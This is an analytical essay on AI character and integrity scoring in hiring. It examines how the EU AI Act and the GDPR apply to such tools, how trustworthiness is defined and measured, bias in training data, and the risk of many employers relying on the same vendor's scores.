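One of the data rules comes close to addressing validity by requiring vendors to set out their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". For example, a vendor that trained its model on strangers' ratings of a short recording would have to state that it assumes those ratings represent dependability. A regulator could then at least question that assumption.

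The amended Act also makes some bias tests easier. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), vendors may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data, such as health information or ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must try other data first, protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Such tests could help fill the large gap in evidence about disabled applicants. Employers may run them too, but the new provision doesn't require employers to do so.

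An employer could take on a vendor's duties if its recruiter pastes transcripts into a general chatbot. The Act treats a company as the provider, its term for a vendor, if the company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The chatbot's developer normally has to give the new provider the documentation and technical help it needs, unless the developer has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer would have to prove the model's accuracy without the developer's help.

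Applicants have narrower rights than the table may suggest. The technical documentation goes to regulators, not to the public. An applicant who is told that a low dependability score led to their rejection still doesn't learn whether they are undependable. Most private employers also don't have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The Act requires that assessment mainly from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers.

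### Whether "accuracy" means validity

The Act doesn't define accuracy. Engineers usually use the word to mean how often a model's output matches the correct answers in a test set. For a character score, someone has to decide what counts as the correct answer. GPT-4's extraversion scores, for example, matched observers' ratings much more closely than people's own answers, and a vendor could report either level of agreement as the scores' accuracy.

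Some measures are misleading. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would steal, the integrity test classified 800 people correctly, an accuracy of 80%. A test that passed everyone would catch none of the 50, yet its accuracy would be 95% because it would be right about the 950 honest applicants.

There is still a good argument that vendors will have to show validity. The Act ties accuracy to a system's intended purpose, and it defines that purpose partly by the vendor's advertising. If a vendor says its games reveal whether applicants share an employer's values, then agreement with the system's training data isn't evidence that they do. The Commission also describes the high-risk requirements as a way to make systems "perform accurately and as intended". For a tool advertised as a predictor of job performance, this suggests that the vendor would need to show criterion validity.

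The Act, however, sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't name an outcome to measure accuracy against. A vendor could claim only that its software reproduces trained raters' judgements, and then report how well it does so. HireVue's agreement with expert raters would be a respectable result for that claim, but it wouldn't show whether the raters were right. The Act therefore gives regulators grounds to demand evidence of validity but doesn't clearly oblige vendors to produce it.

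### Who checks, and when

Vendors of recruitment systems check their own products, and no outside body has to approve a system before it goes on the market. The vendor reviews its documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark, which manufacturers also put on toys and electrical goods. National authorities can later demand the documentation and fine a vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules, with lower limits for small firms.

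Technical standards could make self-assessment stricter. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a vendor who follows one complies with the part of the Act it covers. A standard on accuracy could therefore determine whether a personality score needs evidence from outside the interview.

That standard doesn't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers how a company manages quality, in any sector. A company could have excellent development procedures and still produce a score that measures nothing. A draft standard on managing risks was out for comment in May. In late November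 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are written, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters for character screening because whoever drafts the standard on accuracy may decide what vendors have to prove.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because the standards are missing. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among eight changes that companies should prioritise.

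The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers significantly change the design. This gives vendors some reason to release their products by November 2027 and then leave the design alone. That would be difficult for a company like Talenteria, which updates its software about once a month, though not every update is a significant change.

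### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Until then, the GDPR is the main EU law on the character scores that the AI Act doesn't ban. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. An employer can still automate such a decision if the applicant explicitly consents, a law authorises it, or it is necessary for a contract. If the employer relies on consent or a contract, the applicant can ask for a person to step in and can contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

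Vendors could once argue that Article 22 hardly applied to them, because they only supplied a score and the employer decided. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected a similar argument. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method only in general terms and said that the lender had made the decision.

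The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the woman would have had nobody to ask how the score worked, because the lender didn't know and the agency claimed it hadn't made a decision.

The reasoning seems to apply to jobs as well as loans. An employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, while one that reads every application and treats the score as a minor factor probably doesn't. An employer that follows HireVue's advice to review the top tier first, and fills the job before anyone opens the bottom tier, is somewhere in between. It set no cut-off, but because of their scores, no person saw the bottom-tier applicants' answers.

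The SCHUFA ruling may put more pressure on employers than on vendors. SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account, but a hiring vendor often processes data on the employer's behalf, so the employer bears most of the responsibility under the GDPR.

In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can ask which of their data a company used in an automated decision and how. The company can't just hand over a complicated formula in response. An applicant who learned that short answers had lowered their dependability score would at least have something specific to dispute.

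## Whose idea of trustworthiness the scores contain

Nobody can say whether an honesty score is accurate without first deciding what honesty is. Critics of character screening argue that the software makes this decision badly and then makes it hard to undo. Different critics supply different parts of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. People disagree about what makes someone trustworthy, so any score has to adopt one definition.
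2. Honesty depends on the situation, so a score presents something variable as a fixed quality.
3. Software learns its definition from past judgements, including prejudiced ones.
4. Many employers use the same few products, so one definition can decide who gets work across an industry.

Some of these claims have good evidence behind them, and others are mostly conjecture.

### Competing definitions

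An overt integrity test treats a lenient attitude to theft as a warning sign. The honesty-humility trait in HEXACO is more about sincerity and modesty. An employer that lists "integrity" among its values may mostly want loyalty or obedience.

Suppose Nadia and Owen apply for the same job in a shop and answer five questions truthfully. The questions are invented but resemble those in such tests.

| Statement | Quality | Answer that scores well | Nadia | Owen |
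|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking home stock that the shop was about to throw away is theft | Attitude to theft | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| I would praise a manager I disliked to get promoted | Sincerity | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| I deserve better treatment than most of my colleagues | Modesty | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Problems at work should stay inside the company | Loyalty | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
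| I follow instructions even when I think they are wrong | Obedience | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

Nadia scores well on sincerity and modesty and badly on everything else, while Owen does the reverse. A vendor could sell any of these scales as a measure of trustworthiness, and the choice of scale would decide whether Nadia or Owen got the job.

Real tests ask many more questions, and people who do well on one kind probably tend to do well on the others. But even if two tests correlated at .50, a third of applicants would be in the top half on one and the bottom half on the other.

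Researchers also check the tests against different outcomes. In *Can you really test someone for integrity?*, the psychologist Adrian Furnham (2015) points out that some people call a long lunch break "time theft", although it is hardly comparable to stealing company secrets. He adds that studies tend to get different results when they check the tests against different kinds of misconduct. He notes that employers use these tests to weed out risky applicants, not to find "angels", so passing one is weak evidence of good character by any definition.

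*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* counts promoting one's real achievements in an interview as an honest tactic, and suggests that it can make hiring more accurate. But applicants high in HEXACO modesty may be reluctant to do it. People whom a HEXACO questionnaire would rate as more honest could therefore score lower in an interview that rewards confident accounts of success.

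Some philosophers would say that most of these scales measure the wrong thing. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, not just expecting them to behave predictably. A cashier who would steal if there were no camera above the till is predictable as long as the camera works. Few people would call that cashier trustworthy, though such predictability may be enough for an employer that only wants to prevent losses.

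It is well established that people define trustworthiness in different ways, but this doesn't mean every score is arbitrary. Nearly everyone agrees that a worker who steals from the till is untrustworthy, so a test that predicted only that would avoid most of the dispute. The disagreement grows as the label gets broader, from "unlikely to steal" to "has integrity" or "shares our values".

### Whistleblowers and union members

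The disagreement matters most when an employer's interests conflict with other people's. Suppose a pharmacy assistant discovers that the shop is relabelling expired medicine and reports it to the regulator. Customers would think the assistant trustworthy. People who would do the same should score higher on a test of fairness or sincerity, but they would score lower on a loyalty scale.

Integrity tests could favor the employer's interests without anyone intending it. If a company's disciplinary records list an employee's report to a regulator as "disclosing confidential information", a validation study based on those records will count it as misconduct. A test that screened out likely whistleblowers would then appear more valid. The same could happen with union members if the records list a day on strike as an unexcused absence.

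Private employers in the United States generally may not reject applicants for supporting a union, and the EU AI Act bans software that deduces union membership from biometric data. But it would be hard to apply either rule to a score that lowered union supporters' chances as a side effect of measuring "loyalty" or "cooperation".

No published study appears to compare the integrity scores of whistleblowers or union activists with those of their colleagues, so it is unknown whether any of this happens. Such a study would be fairly easy, since researchers could give existing tests to people who have reported wrongdoing and to others in similar jobs.

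### How stable honesty is

In a study published in 1928, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without being noticed. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely than others to be dishonest in a different one, and the average correlation between two kinds of test was about .23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of specific habits rather than one general trait.

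Walter Mischel extended this criticism to personality in general in 1968, arguing that behaviour in one situation rarely correlates above .30 with behaviour in another. The philosopher John Doris applied it to ethics in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that people may have narrow traits, such as being honest about money at work, but few have the broad virtues that words like "honest" suggest. If this view, called situationism, is right, a general honesty score describes a trait that most people don't have.

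The main reply, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein made in 1979, is that a single occasion is a poor measure of anyone. One exam question is also a poor measure of how much a student knows, but the average of fifty questions can be a good one. The usual formula for the reliability of an average is

reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of occasions and r is the correlation between any two of them. The table applies it to Hartshorne and May's .23.

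| Occasions averaged | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | .23 |
| 4 | .54 |
| 9 | .73 |
| 25 | .88 |

So the same data that seem to be evidence against a trait of honesty also imply that some children were consistently more honest than others, once enough of their behaviour was counted. This rules out the strong claim that honesty is not a trait at all. But a child's average is still a poor guide to any one occasion. Even if someone knew each child's long-run average perfectly, their predictions would correlate with the results of a single test at only √.23, or about .48.

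An employer worried about years of small losses cares about the average, which a good measure could predict. Predicting a single large fraud is much harder. Furnham thinks integrity tests probably measure something stable, but says testing alone won't stop theft, because much of it has causes other than dishonest people. Better stock control can reduce theft by people with any score.

The reply is a better defence of questionnaires than of interview software. Someone who answers fifty questions about how they usually behave is summarising many occasions, even if selectively, while an applicant who answers "Tell me about a time that you acted with integrity" picks one occasion to describe.

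There is some evidence that such questions reveal little about later choices. In the experiment that tested whether GPT-5 could predict people's answers to dilemmas, Su and colleagues also asked 26 of the participants four fixed questions, on topics such as a compromise they had been forced to make and a time when they had broken a rule. Given these answers and the rest of the interview, GPT-5 predicted 39.4% of the choices correctly, about as many as it did with no information about the person. The study was small and the dilemmas were hypothetical, so such questions could still predict conduct at work.

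### Learning an employer's preferences

Software needs examples of the people it is supposed to find. Some vendors use observer ratings, which reflect whatever impresses the observers. Others use an employer's current staff, so the scores may reflect how those people were hired.

The sociologist Lauren Rivera (2012) found in *Hiring as Cultural Matching* that employers at elite professional service firms wanted candidates who were competent but also similar to themselves in tastes, experiences, leisure pursuits and self-presentation. She reports that concerns about shared culture often outweighed concerns about productivity alone. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Playmates vs. Professionals*, more than 70% of the law-firm evaluators she interviewed named fit as the most important criterion.

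A model that learned from the staff of such a firm could treat shared hobbies as a sign of ability without anyone telling it to. Suppose 80% of the staff mention a competitive sport in interviews, compared with 40% of other people, and that sport is unrelated to how well people work. Mentioning a sport would double an applicant's odds of resembling the staff (80/40), and not mentioning one would cut the odds to a third (20/60), a sixfold difference between two equally able applicants.

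The games company Pymetrics trained its models in a way that left them open to this problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company used at least 50 current employees in a role as examples of people to recommend, and random profiles from its database as examples of people to reject. This comparison shows how the employees differ from other people in the database, but it can't separate what makes them good at the job from what got them hired. To do that, the company would have needed to compare good and bad workers in the same role.

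Rivera studied people at elite firms, not software, so her work doesn't show that any product has learned to prefer a certain kind of leisure. Games may also pick up less about social background than interviews do. It is well established that models reproduce patterns in their examples and that employers hire people like themselves. How much of that hiring pattern ends up in the models used at a typical shop or warehouse is still a guess.

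Drage and Mackereth (2022) claim in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* that the tools help to produce the "ideal candidate" they are supposed to identify, partly because applicants learn to behave in ways the software seems to reward. They also criticise scores for "culture fit", a phrase that employers have long used to justify excluding people by race and sex. Their evidence comes from the marketing of three vendors, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, so it does not show what the products did.

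Experiments by Goergen and colleagues have since supported the claim that applicants adapt, but the participants changed their answers, not necessarily their characters. Nobody seems to have tested the much larger claim that years of applying for jobs through software changes how people behave.

### The comparison with physiognomy

Physiognomy is the belief that faces reveal character, and phrenology is the belief that the shape of the skull does. Both are discredited, and several scholars argue that hiring software has revived them.

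In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) want lawmakers to ban software that infers traits such as character, ability or future success from people's physical or behavioural characteristics, which they call physiognomic AI. They compare modern products with an 1870s lecture by Lorenzo Fowler, an American phrenologist who promised that his method would help people choose good servants and said that people had often asked him to assess slaves in the market. Their modern example is Inclusive.hr, which claimed to judge how "adventurous" or "cultured" an applicant was from a thirty-second recording of their face and voice. Drage and Mackereth add that Katherine Blackford brought face analysis into personnel management in the early twentieth century.

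The history justifies demanding strong evidence from anyone who sells character readings from faces, but it can't show whether a particular product works. Stark and Hutson say that these systems predict no better than random numbers or simple hand-made scores, but the algorithm in the photograph study matched people's questionnaire answers weakly, which is still better than random. Their definition of physiognomy is also so broad that it would include a driving test, which infers ability from behaviour.

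A more precise objection is that the information in a photograph may come largely from how people choose to present themselves. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed others' social class from dating-site pictures and were right about 57% of the time. With photographs taken under standard conditions, accuracy was only 51.5%, barely better than chance. Most of the signal had apparently come from choices such as clothes, pose or lighting. If a personality score from a LinkedIn photograph works the same way, it partly measures whether the applicant could afford a good photographer.

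*Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) criticises an algorithm that other researchers had built to score trustworthiness from facial features. The algorithm used a judgement about someone's face to predict how they would behave, but people's immediate judgements of character from faces are often wrong. This criticism applies directly to hiring software that scores faces, but much less to software that scores only transcripts or typed answers.

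Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, suggest a way to bring such objections into audits. Auditors would record a tool's purpose, data and method, along with the assumptions about people behind it and where those assumptions came from. Their example is software that rates trustworthiness from the emotions it detects in a video interview. If expressions are not linked to trustworthiness, checking whether the software works "as intended" is pointless, because the intended method is itself mistaken. New York's bias audits would not catch a mistake of this kind.

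Their examples show how the method can go wrong. They trace Pymetrics' games to eugenics, through the idea that testing can reveal innate ability. That history may be accurate, but the idea could still be true, and only evidence about retests and job performance could show whether the games work. For Humantic AI, they list the assumption that personality is stable and predicts performance, which is partly right when personality is measured by questionnaire. Humantic AI's scores failed instead because they changed when the person hadn't.

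### When many employers use one vendor

The Office of Technology Assessment worried long ago that integrity tests could cause the same honest people to be turned down for one job after another, and that concern applies to software too. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) suggests that shared components, such as training data, could make employers' decisions more alike even when they buy different products.

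Suppose software wrongly rejects 40% of good applicants. A good applicant who applies to ten employers whose tools make unrelated mistakes has a 0.4¹⁰ chance of being rejected by all of them, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten employers use the same tool in the same way, the chance is 40%.

Bommasani and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether this happens. Pymetrics gave them records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, and could not veto their findings. The games were meant to measure traits such as altruism, trust and willingness to take risks, and abilities such as planning. On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation from the software. The middle column of the table shows how often an applicant would not be recommended to any employer they applied to if each decision were independent and had that average rate.

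| Positions applied for | Never recommended, if decisions were independent | Never recommended, in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% |

In the researchers' own comparison, which allowed for some positions being harder to get than others, applicants were still rejected from every position they applied for more often than expected by chance, no matter how many applications they made.

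Pymetrics stored the results of an applicant's games for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Someone who played badly because they were tired or distracted could be judged on that result by every employer they applied to that used Pymetrics during that time.

The figures don't show that these rejections were mistakes. Applicants differ, so even perfect software would reject some people repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance. They contrast their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. But the researchers in that experiment designed the applications to be about equally attractive, so the companies had much less to agree on. The contrast therefore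 overstates how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor.

The data also add to the earlier Pymetrics audit's findings on bias. Across all positions combined, the company's software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of .90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test had a statistically significant ratio below .80 for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

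### Whether a shared score leaves more people out of work

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the fear of exclusion is largely mistaken. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be out of work whichever algorithms employers use. If firms all rank applicants the same way, the applicant who comes second at one firm will come first at the next, because the top applicant has already taken a job.

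In one example, there are three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share one ranking, there are six possible orders, and any given candidate comes last in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of orders, and the candidate misses out in 12. The chance of being left without a job is one in three either way.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared software leaves more people without jobs, but a weaker answer to the claim that it rejects the same people each time. Suppose the jobs in the example last a year and everyone then reapplies. With one shared ranking that never changes, a candidate has a one in three chance of being out of work for five years running. If the firms judged everyone afresh and separately each year, the chance would be (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243.

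Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would change its rankings as people gained experience and qualifications. That is reasonable for software that reads CVs, but vendors sell character scores as measures of lasting traits, so a low score is supposed to stay low. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that separate employers who judged people accurately would tend to reject the same people. The case against a shared score therefore depends on how much error it contains. When employers judge applicants separately, their mistakes partly cancel out over a person's career, but a mistake in a shared score keeps recurring. This is a serious concern for AI character scores, because most have weak evidence of validity.

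Employers may lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that can either share a vendor's ranking or use their own less accurate judgement. Each firm can be better off choosing the vendor, whatever the others do, and yet the firms can end up with worse workers on average than if they had all judged for themselves. This is because a second independent opinion adds information and a second copy of the same opinion doesn't. (Raghavan worked on both papers, and the later one accepts this objection as more convincing than the one about exclusion.)

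It is uncertain how close hiring is to a monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue in 2023, but companies can use its video interviews without its scores, and its models differ by job. At Pymetrics, only 42 models served more than one company.

Hedden and Raghavan describe a remedy that the philosopher Kathleen Creel prefers, in which each employer adds some randomness to its screening. An employer could, for example, interview a few low scorers chosen by lottery. This would give people whom the software misjudges a chance to be hired. It would also show how low scorers perform once hired, evidence that most studies of these tools lack.

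### The case for an explicit score

Employers judged character long before they had software to do it, and they would continue if governments banned the software. The people Rivera studied preferred applicants like themselves without any algorithm. Unstructured interviews predict job performance poorly, and the recruiters in the experiment by Avery and colleagues seemed to form an early impression and stick to it. Human judgement can also shut the same people out everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* notes that hiring managers who share the same social biases will mistakenly reject similar people.

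Defenders of scoring can add that others can check the software's judgements. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct when a single algorithm produces the results. In the Pymetrics study, for example, researchers could rerun the software, which nobody could do with an interviewer. They scored each of 939 applicants with 495 models, including those for jobs the person had never applied for. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so nobody was rejected by every model. But when the researchers limited people to jobs like the ones they had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

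An employer could never learn this about its human interviewers. The defence is strong, but it depends on someone having access to the data. Pymetrics volunteered its data, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. Applicants usually can't see their scores.

Seeing a score also doesn't show applicants how the trait was defined. If an employer writes that dependability means arriving on time and finishing agreed work, applicants and staff can argue about whether that is right. A model trained on raters' judgements contains no written definition, only weights on hundreds of numbers that few people could interpret. A written definition works just as well when people do the scoring, as in a structured interview, so this defence supports clear criteria more than it supports AI.

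The claim that the software fixes a definition of good character in place is the least tested part of the argument. Harver tailors its reports to each client and Talenteria often changes its software, which suggests that the definition isn't fixed, though it may change without anyone at the employer noticing. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow employers for several years before and after they bought a tool, and record whom they hired and promoted and what they meant by good character.
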